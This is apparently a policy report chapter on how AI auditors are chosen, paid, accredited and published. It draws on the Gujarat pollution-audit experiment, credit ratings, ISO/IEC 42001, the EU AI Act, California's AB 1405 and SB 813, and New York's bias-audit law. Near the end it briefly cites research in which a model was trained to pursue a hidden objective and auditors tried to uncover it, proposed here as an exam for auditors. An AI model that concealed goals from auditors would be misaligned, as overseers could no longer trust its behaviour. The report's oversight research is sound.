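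The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI. The code requires companies to give evaluators adequate access, time and resources, but sets no minimum fee. A company could therefore offer too little money, receive no applications and claim the exception.

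After release, companies must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The code lets the company choose its evaluator. It defines "independent external" evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but does not specify how large a fee would create financial dependence.

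### How companies shop for a lenient auditor

Suppose a developer can choose between two auditors who charge the same fee. It expects one to report three serious failings and the other to report none. If customers and regulators cannot tell which auditor is more careful, the developer has an incentive to hire the second. The first auditor then loses work and must soften its reports or leave the market. An auditor may soften its reports without being bribed or replaced, because it knows the developer could hire someone else.

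Car inspectors compete on leniency for the same reason. As Raji and colleagues note, drivers are less likely to return to a station that has failed their car.

Reputation can discourage developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. A developer that wants to convince a sceptical insurer may prefer an auditor known for being strict. The AI evaluation community is small, and its members know which organisations do careful work, but an ordinary customer who sees that a model "passed an independent audit" does not know this. Under the voluntary White House agreement, the six AI companies hire their own auditors, so reputation may be the main check on which auditors they choose.

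### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor shopping comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Board. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

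Few people trusted the results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably selling reports without doing all the work.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

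- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
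- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had also reported readings just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious, at 73 per cent of the plants. The colleges found such readings at only 19 per cent.

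Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

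Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports this as a 28 per cent cut. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the measured effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

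The share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear a severe penalty from the Board. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

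The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, though, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other, because re-checks do little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

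The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy on polluters. The new system also did not lead more plants to submit audits; about 30 per cent failed to do so each year, much as before.

Gujarat adopted a revised scheme across the state in January 2015, three years after the Board approved it, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that funded the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so officials cannot influence the choice, and the plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL does not report in its account how the state-wide version affected pollution.

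### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI audits. Gujarat already had certificates, rotation and penalties for false reports, but auditors still misled the regulator when plants could choose and pay them. An AI rule that relied on these safeguards could fail too. The link between honest reports and penalties should also carry over, since a developer has little reason to fix a problem if nothing happens when an auditor reports it.

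Random assignment is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Only a handful of developers build the most capable models, and few organisations can audit them. The same auditors and developers would meet repeatedly, and a developer might guess which auditor it would get next. Since new auditors need time to learn how a company works, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year in complex settings such as financial auditing, and this seems right for AI too.

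The bigger difference is that AI audits can't be checked cheaply against an objective measurement. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney, use the same method and compare the numbers. Travel, sampling and laboratory work for an audit cost roughly $500. No comparable measurement shows whether a safeguard against cyberattacks is adequate, so a second AI audit might only produce another opinion, and it could cost as much as the first.

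Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits only the parts of an AI audit that someone else can check, such as test scores, the version of the model tested or the number of alerts that staff reviewed. Paying them to match a second team's judgement of what is "adequate" would reward them for guessing the conventional answer. Another approach is to plant a known flaw and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for contracts of this kind, and consider re-checks a good substitute in their own setting.

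Gujarat also had unusually favourable politics. 3ie reports that the regulator, civil society, industry and the auditors agreed that the old system was failing, and that the regulator helped to run the study. AI developers have no such agreement about auditors, and most have barely begun to hire them.

### Credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. The usual explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Published AI audits would have the same problem, because a hospital that can read a report for free has no reason to help pay for it.

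Once borrowers paid for ratings, they could shop around. A bank selling mortgage securities could show them to several rating agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

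These studies are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because agencies can differ in other ways. But they show the same pattern in a market dominated by a few famous firms, where reputation should have worked well.

Reforms mostly left borrowers free to choose which credit rating agency rated them. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which borrowers would pay agencies upfront, so that a borrower could not withhold the fee until it saw a rating it liked. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate complex securities. The large agencies objected that guaranteed work would give them less reason to compete on quality. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and the financial regulator did not introduce the assignment system.

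Credit ratings are easier to check than AI audits because borrowers eventually repay or default. An AI auditor who wrongly concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely may never be proved wrong, so reputation is an even weaker safeguard for AI audits than for ratings.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. They recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and they call for urgent research.

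**Assignment by a regulator.** Raji and colleagues favour letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Rating agencies opposed a similar plan for their own industry. EU lawmakers took the opposite approach in their proposal for the Digital Services Act, under which large online platforms choose and pay their auditors. The agencies' objection has some force, because guaranteed work can make auditors careless even if it also makes them more honest. Gujarat dealt with this by re-checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy. Officials may also favour particular auditors, which is a reason to draw names at random from an approved list.

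**A levy on developers.** In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose a fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. No developer appears to have publicly accepted or rejected the plan.

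If the charge were based on capital spending, a company that builds its own data centres would pay much more than one that rents the same computing power, because rent is not capital spending. A charge based on revenue would avoid this problem but miss a developer that trains a powerful model before it has anything to sell. A fund that starts with industry money could also become dependent on the industry as a whole, even if no single company could pick its assessor.

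In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine audit regimes, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could handle governance, security and simpler tests under public oversight. Public money and industry fees would fund this arrangement.

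Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in other industries but don't assess how well it works. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Brundage and colleagues oppose relying entirely on governments, which may lack expertise, capacity and speed. Public testers can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues recount that the US standards agency's regular tests of face recognition overlooked large differences in error rates between racial groups for years, until outside researchers drew attention to them.

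**Insurers.** An insurer that must pay for accidents wants to know how likely they are, so Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for audits. (Two of the authors work for AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit.) Boiler insurance is an old precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

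Koivula and Tlaie also want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies with credible assessments, but they warn that AI risks may be global and that the idea depends on strong liability laws. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. An insurer also pays only up to the limit of its policy, so if the limit is $100 million, it has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one.

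**Philanthropy.** Donations let evaluators examine companies that would never hire them, and few people object to donations as a supplement to other funding. But they are a poor main source of money because they are unpredictable and some donors have ties to AI companies.

### Five developers and five audits

Suppose five developers each need a $1 million audit, and five approved auditors are available. With direct hiring, each developer picks an auditor and pays the bill. Alternatively, an independent fund could assign the auditors at random and pay them from a levy on the developers' revenue. If that revenue totals $50 billion, a levy of 0.01 per cent raises the $5 million needed.

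| Developer | Yearly revenue | Payment under direct hiring | Payment under the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $1 million | $2 million |
| B | $15 billion | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| C | $10 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $4 billion | $1 million | $400,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Total | $50 billion | $5 million | $5 million |

If the fund needs another $500,000 for re-checks and administration, the rate rises to 0.011 per cent and A pays $2.2 million.

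If developer A hires its auditor directly, it can drop the auditor after a critical report, and the auditor loses $1 million a year. Under the levy, A can only ask the fund for a replacement if it shows that the auditor has a conflict of interest, such as shares in B. The auditor can withdraw for the same reason, and the fund can drop an auditor whose work fails a re-check. If the fund assigns one developer to each auditor, each auditor earns $1 million however critical its report is.

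Random assignment offers less protection if many auditors have conflicts of interest. If three of the five auditors used to work for A or hold its shares, only two can audit A. If one of those two also has a conflict, A knows in advance which auditor it will get.

A also keeps some influence because it provides 40 per cent of the fund's money. If the levy were voluntary, A could threaten to stop paying. The law should therefore make payment compulsory and give large contributors no extra say over which auditors are listed or how they are assigned.

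A could fairly complain that it pays twice the cost of its own audit while E pays a tenth of the cost of its own. One answer is that A's models probably reach more people. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and E might have the riskiest model.

A simpler option is for each developer to pay a flat $1 million into the fund, which still assigns the auditors. This resembles Gujarat's current system. It removes the subsidy, and developers still can't choose or drop their auditors. E would pay 0.1 per cent of its $1 billion revenue, 20 times the percentage A would pay, but it can afford that. A revenue-based levy makes more sense if the law also covers much smaller developers.

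If lawmakers let companies keep hiring their own auditors, they can still make it harder to shop for a lenient one. They could require multi-year appointments, payment before the auditor reaches a conclusion, and a regulator's consent before a company dismisses its auditor. They could also copy a US rule that requires public companies to announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old one.

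## Deciding who may audit: accreditation, registration and licensing

A fund that assigns auditors at random needs a list of approved auditors to draw from. Companies that hire their own auditors, and people who read the reports, need some sign that an auditor is competent. Governments and private bodies offer several kinds of official recognition, which differ greatly in how much auditors are tested.

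### What each form of recognition tests

| Form | Who gets it | What it tests | What losing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A firm or a person | Sometimes only that the applicant supplied the required information | A public listing or, if registration is compulsory, the right to do the work |
| Licensing | A firm or a person | Whatever the law demands, usually exams, experience and good conduct | The legal right to practise |
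| Accreditation | An auditing organisation | Competence and impartiality, judged from documents and from watching real audits | Customers who insist on accreditation, and any legal role that depends on it |
| Certification of a person | An individual auditor | Usually training, experience and an exam | A credential, though the person can usually keep working |

An American accountant who loses a licence can no longer sign audits of company accounts. By contrast, a firm that certifies companies against international standards can usually stay in business without accreditation, but will lose any customers who want an accredited certificate.

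A rule may need to cover both individuals and firms, because a firm may soften a well-qualified auditor's reports to please its clients, and even a firm with good procedures may send someone who doesn't understand the client's models. Individual AI auditors can already get a credential with some official backing. PECB (2026), which certifies professionals, announced that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, had accredited its scheme for lead auditors of AI management systems on 18 August.

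A scheme's name does not reliably indicate how strict it is. In Britain, "professional registration" means that an authority has assessed someone's skills against a professional standard. California's new register of AI auditors will not require this assessment. A drafter should therefore specify the assessment required as well as the scheme's name.

### The ISO chain

The most developed system for recognising AI auditors comes from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. It works in three steps:

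1. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS, follows ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for organisations that accredit others. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review each other's work.
2. The accreditation body assesses a certifier, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). It uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI.
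3. The certifier audits a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for an AI management system. This is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to manage its AI. If the company passes, it gets a certificate.

UKAS assessors watch certifiers at work but do not audit the AI companies themselves. In September 2025, UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to accreditation, and 12 more were in a second group. BSI became the first to complete the process, in November (BSI, 2025). By March 2026 it also had accreditation from the Dutch and American accreditation bodies, according to BSI (2026).

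ISO and the IEC published 42001, the standard for companies, in December 2023, but did not release 42006, the rules for auditors who certify companies against it, until July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Anthropic announced its 42001 certificate six months before 42006 came out.

NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces the requirements for certifiers in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Auditors need a university-level education or equivalent professional training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience, such as three audits of management systems in the past five years.

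The certifier may not give the companies it certifies advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Its auditors may point out an opportunity to improve but may not recommend a specific solution.

Before the audit, the certifier must also ask whether the company will withhold any material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without this material, it must tell the company that the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access.

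A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier does a two-stage audit at the start, a smaller check in each of the next two years and a full audit before the certificate expires.

### What the certificate does not show

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any model is safe. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products or services as certified. NABCB's checklist notes that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

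Suppose a developer's procedures require staff to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and a senior manager to approve the results. The certifier checks several releases and finds a test report and a signature for each. One report shows that the model could give attackers substantial help and that the manager accepted the risk under the company's rules. The developer has followed its procedures and could keep its certificate, even if most outside experts would have opposed the release.

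The certifier must check that the company has identified the controls it needs and met its objectives. But the company chooses those objectives, so the certificate has the same weakness as an audit against a company's own safety policy. An auditor with one year of AI experience may also be unable to tell whether the cyberattack test was any good.

The scope of a certificate also matters, because a company might seek certification for the division that runs its customer-service chatbot but not for the one that trains its most capable models. A cautious buyer should ask the certifier, which must confirm a certificate's scope to anyone who asks.

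The certificate still has some use. For a hospital buying an AI tool, it is evidence that the supplier assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and has had an outsider check its procedures. This is better evidence than a supplier's unsupported promise, but it does not replace a test of the tool.

### Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, some AI systems will need approval from a notified body before a company can sell them. Notified bodies already check products such as medical devices and lifts. They are often private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that checks its product.

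To become a notified body under the AI Act, an organisation applies to the notifying authority in its own country and lists the types of AI system it wants to assess. It can support its application with an accreditation certificate or other evidence of competence. The authority checks its staff, independence, cybersecurity and liability insurance. A notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses and of their competitors, and it must not help design the systems or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement.

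If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relied on other evidence. The Commission then puts the organisation on a public list. If a notified body later fails to meet the requirements, its national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate doubts about its competence.

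The Act requires fewer outside checks than its long list of "high-risk" uses might suggest:

| Type of system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the official European standards and chooses to check the system itself |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider itself |
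| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | A notified body, if the product's own law requires one |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | No notified body; separate duties apply |

In the EU, a provider of a biometric system must use an outside assessor, called a notified body, while official standards are missing. Once standards exist, a provider that follows them in full can assess its own system, so the need for outside checks may shrink. The EU therefore relies on outside judgement where the criteria are least settled, which is also where that judgement is hardest to check.

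The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties that will create most of their work. Those duties will now apply to the listed uses, including biometrics, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

A notified body can see more than an ISO certifier usually would. It examines the system's technical documentation and, where relevant, its training and test data. If all other reasonable means are not enough, it can also ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. Its certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for regulated products, and substantial changes to the system require a new assessment.

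### California's compulsory register

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 controls who may do certain audits, and SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of expertise.

Under AB 1405, whose text CalMatters reproduces, California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

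AB 1405 would cover a review of whether a developer follows its safety framework, as SB 53 requires. It probably would not cover a test of whether a model can help design a virus, unless the test formed part of such a review. Journalists who probe a public chatbot probably don't need to register, because they examine its answers, not the company's internal controls. If the agency reads the law this way, AB 1405 will not exclude journalists, which Costanza-Chock and colleagues feared accreditation might do.

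To register, an auditor must provide:

- contact details and a description of its services in up to 500 words
- the California laws it audits against
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- its standard procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy

The law does not require an exam, a minimum amount of experience or a trial audit. The register must state that a listing is not an endorsement by the state, but an auditor's customers may not see that statement. Auditors must also display their registration numbers in advertisements, which could make the listing look like a mark of quality.

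AB 1405 mostly deals with auditors' competence after they register. The people working on each audit must collectively have the necessary skills, and they must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency can adopt further professional standards, so it could make the requirements stricter without a new law.

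Accountants must register too, but are exempt from some other duties. If they follow their own profession's rules, the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence, competence and the content of reports. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which carries out its own investigation.

This partial exemption avoids some duplicate supervision. The Board warned about overlapping responsibilities in 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. But accountants' rules were not written for AI. Although they require members to be competent for the work they accept, an accountancy licence is not evidence that someone can test a safeguard against cyberattacks.

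The register could be expensive for small auditors. In 2025 the agency estimated the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the enacted law lets the agency charge annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running it. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 on average. That would be 2.5 per cent of yearly income for an evaluator that earns $4 million, but a much smaller share for a large accounting firm. Fees that rise with an auditor's revenue would be fairer, and the legislature could also pay part of the cost.

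Some auditors may find that California's law conflicts with the ISO rules. AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from recommending specific solutions to the companies they certify. A firm that did both kinds of audit for one company would have to describe the remedies in very general terms or argue that describing them was not appropriate.

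### California's voluntary designation

SB 813 does test auditors' expertise, but no company has to use the scheme. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must give evidence of their qualifications and explain the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of an AI system, have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the company.

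An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Each year it must report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements, poor records, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

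An IVO designation is a mark of expertise, and an organization that loses it may still be allowed to audit. If it is on the AB 1405 register, it can continue covered audits unless the agency also removes it from the register. The agency should coordinate the two removal procedures, since an auditor too careless to be an IVO may also be too careless to check compliance with state law.

The first version of SB 813, in 2025, would have created a legal presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. The enacted law offers companies much less. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and only if the audit followed a standard identified under the law.

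Suppose an AI system misses a patient's tumour and the patient sues the developer. Under the 2025 bill, if the developer had a certificate, the court would have assumed it had been careful unless the patient proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, the developer can present its audit as evidence, and the patient can reply that the auditor tested an older version. The enacted approach is safer while nobody knows how good independent verification organisations will be, but it gives companies less reason to hire one.

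Legislators also dropped a plan for a seven-member state commission that would have written two levels of AI safety standards. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes this version of the bill, which was before the committee in July. Under the final law, the agency must instead consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

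The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework. Other states have worked on the same idea. Virginia's HB 797 also concerns independent verification organizations, and the trade association TechNet has pointed to a bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. TechNet worries that companies operating nationwide will face conflicting definitions of good practice.

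A national licence would address that. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the bill, a federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications and suspend or revoke licences. The largest AI developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. An IVO that lost its licence would therefore lose this legally required work, whereas one that loses a California designation loses mainly prestige.

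### Why Britain began with individuals

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, a broad term for checking and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government could build a profession by certifying or registering individuals, certify particular processes such as bias audits, or accredit firms. It chose to start with individuals.

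The government's main reason was that the market was not mature enough for the other two. Firms offered such different services that general requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and few standards existed for an accreditation body to apply. Certifying a process too early could suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not, and could discourage firms from improving it. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government cited a scheme for certifying cybersecurity products that took six months to a year on average and that many firms avoided because of the cost.

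The government did not think Britain was ready for a regulated profession either. Research with the Alan Turing Institute had found no clear route into AI auditing, and firms were mostly training auditors themselves. The government planned to agree on a code of ethics and a list of skills first, then work towards certification or registration, possibly beginning with auditors.

Progress has been slow. The government published the roadmap in September 2025 but did not announce the consortium that would carry it out until June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium, whose members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS lists the first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process, a skills framework and guidance on the information auditors need. Certification of individual auditors under the plan is still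 some way off, and *One year on*, by the technology industry's trade association techUK, treats the path to it as a question for discussion.

Accreditation has advanced faster than the profession. UKAS accredited BSI about ten weeks after the government had called the market too immature to benefit fully from accreditation. UKAS could move quickly because it accredited BSI for only one service, certifying management systems, which already had a published standard. The roadmap itself had suggested that this kind of accreditation might be the most feasible in the near term.

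### How the US recognises product-testing laboratories

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a long-standing scheme that recognises private laboratories to test the safety of electrical equipment and other products used at work.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new power tool to factories. It pays a recognised laboratory to test the tool against a published safety standard. If the tool passes, the manufacturer can put the laboratory's mark on it. The laboratory also inspects the manufacturer's factory periodically to check that new tools still match the one it tested.

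OSHA requires laboratories to have suitable equipment, trained staff and procedures for handling complaints. They must be completely independent of the manufacturers and sellers of the products they test, and of the employers who use those products. Recognition lasts five years and can be renewed. It covers only particular test standards, so a laboratory competent to test power tools may have no authority to approve gas detectors. A laboratory that loses its recognition can no longer approve products for the workplaces that OSHA regulates, so manufacturers have little reason to keep paying it.

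OSHA's rules used to name two organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. A smaller laboratory, MET, challenged this in court, and in 1988 OSHA adopted rules that let any laboratory apply for recognition if it met the criteria. An AI law that named particular evaluators, or accepted only accounting firms, would risk protecting established firms in the same way.

Two features of the scheme would work well for AI. Recognition could be limited to specific tasks, so that an evaluator might be approved to test safeguards against cyberattacks but not to judge biological risks. Auditors could also be required to recheck systems after approving them, as laboratories do when they visit factories. This would help catch drift from the approved configuration.

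The main difference is that laboratories had decades of experience before OSHA set up the scheme, with Underwriters Laboratories testing since 1894. By 1988 engineers had agreed methods for testing whether a tool would give its user an electric shock, and two competent laboratories should get the same result. AI evaluators have no comparable method for showing that a model will never help an attacker. OSHA's scheme therefore shows how to recognise testers once good tests exist, but offers less guidance on what to do before then.

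### Recognise auditors now or wait?

Business groups argue that California is moving too early. In a letter opposing AB 1405 in 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked agreed audit procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, the opponents warned of costly and inconsistent audits that could damage trust in both AI and auditing. They wanted voluntary outside assessments or self-assessments first.

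In 2026, the Chamber objected to SB 813 on different grounds, arguing that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It said established standards bodies, by contrast, can bring together thousands of specialists.

Supporters replied that waiting has drawbacks too. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that this gap becomes harder to defend as systems grow more capable. It favoured a standing commission because experts could update its standards more easily than legislators can amend a statute. TechEquity Action, another advocacy group, had argued in 2025 that a new field needs structure and standards to grow. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, expected a new market to attract auditors and thought a public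 register would help companies find them.

The Chamber's criticism of the commission was reasonable, and legislators removed the commission from SB 813. The remaining bill is close to the voluntary approach that business groups had asked for. Their complaint about weak professional requirements still applies to AB 1405, because an auditor can join the register without showing any skill. But that supports adding a competence test rather than leaving the market open to anyone.

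The strongest reason for caution is that an accreditation body can only assess what it knows how to check. If there is no agreed way to judge whether an evaluator can find dangerous behaviour in a model, the body will look at training hours, written procedures and past audits instead. Evaluators will then spend their time meeting those requirements, and a firm could meet them very well without ever finding a serious flaw.

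The criteria for auditors in ISO/IEC 42006 might favour established firms. Someone who has audited information security for years and has one year of AI experience can qualify, but a researcher who has spent six years finding flaws in AI models and has never audited a management system cannot. The researcher can join the team as a technical expert, but an auditor must accompany them. These criteria may be sensible for an audit of procedures, but a law that applied them to tests of advanced models would exclude some of the people best able to do the tests.

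The standard expects the leader of an audit team to have trained under someone who has done at least three AI management audits. Because nobody has experience of a new kind of audit at first, the standard accepts experience with information security audits instead for a transition period of up to two years. Any new scheme needs a temporary route like this, but it tends to give firms from the related profession an early advantage.

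Waiting does not avoid these problems, because companies already buy AI audits and can meanwhile keep shopping for lenient auditors. The UK government counted more than 524 firms in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, but it could not tell how good their services were. No organisation with UKAS accreditation was then certifying people's skills in AI assurance. Methods are also unlikely to improve unless people carry out audits and compare the results.

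A regulator could register every auditor now, require them to publish their methods and conflicts of interest, and remove those who lie. It could then accredit auditors for particular tasks as good tests of competence become available, starting with work that people already know how to check, such as sampling records and confirming which version of a model the auditor tested. Accreditation for judging whether safeguards are adequate against a catastrophic attack would come much later.

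For technical work, a practical exam would be better than a count of training hours. The regulator could give applicants a model with a hidden flaw and see whether they find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Such an exam would let a small research group compete with a large accounting firm, as long as both had the same access. The examiners would need to change the flaw each time, and a pass would show only that an applicant could find the kinds of flaws the examiners had thought to plant.

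Early accreditation should also expire quickly, perhaps after two years, and auditors should have to pass the latest test to renew it. Otherwise the first firms to qualify could keep their status under outdated criteria while newcomers faced harder ones. Established auditors should be able to advise on the tests but should not have the final say over who else may enter the market.

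## Publishing the results

Outsiders can't rely on an audit they aren't allowed to read. A publication rule has to specify what the report contains, who receives the full text, what the public sees and how soon. It should also specify who may remove passages and whether the auditor may object if the company misdescribes the findings. New York City and the European Union both require companies to publish audits, but their rules leave some of these points open.

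### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

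impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the tool passes 100 men and 60 women to the next round, the selection rates are 50 per cent and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. When the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

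By custom, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but not proof that an employer broke the law. This "four-fifths rule" comes from federal guidance on employment discrimination. The tool in the example would have had to pass 80 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

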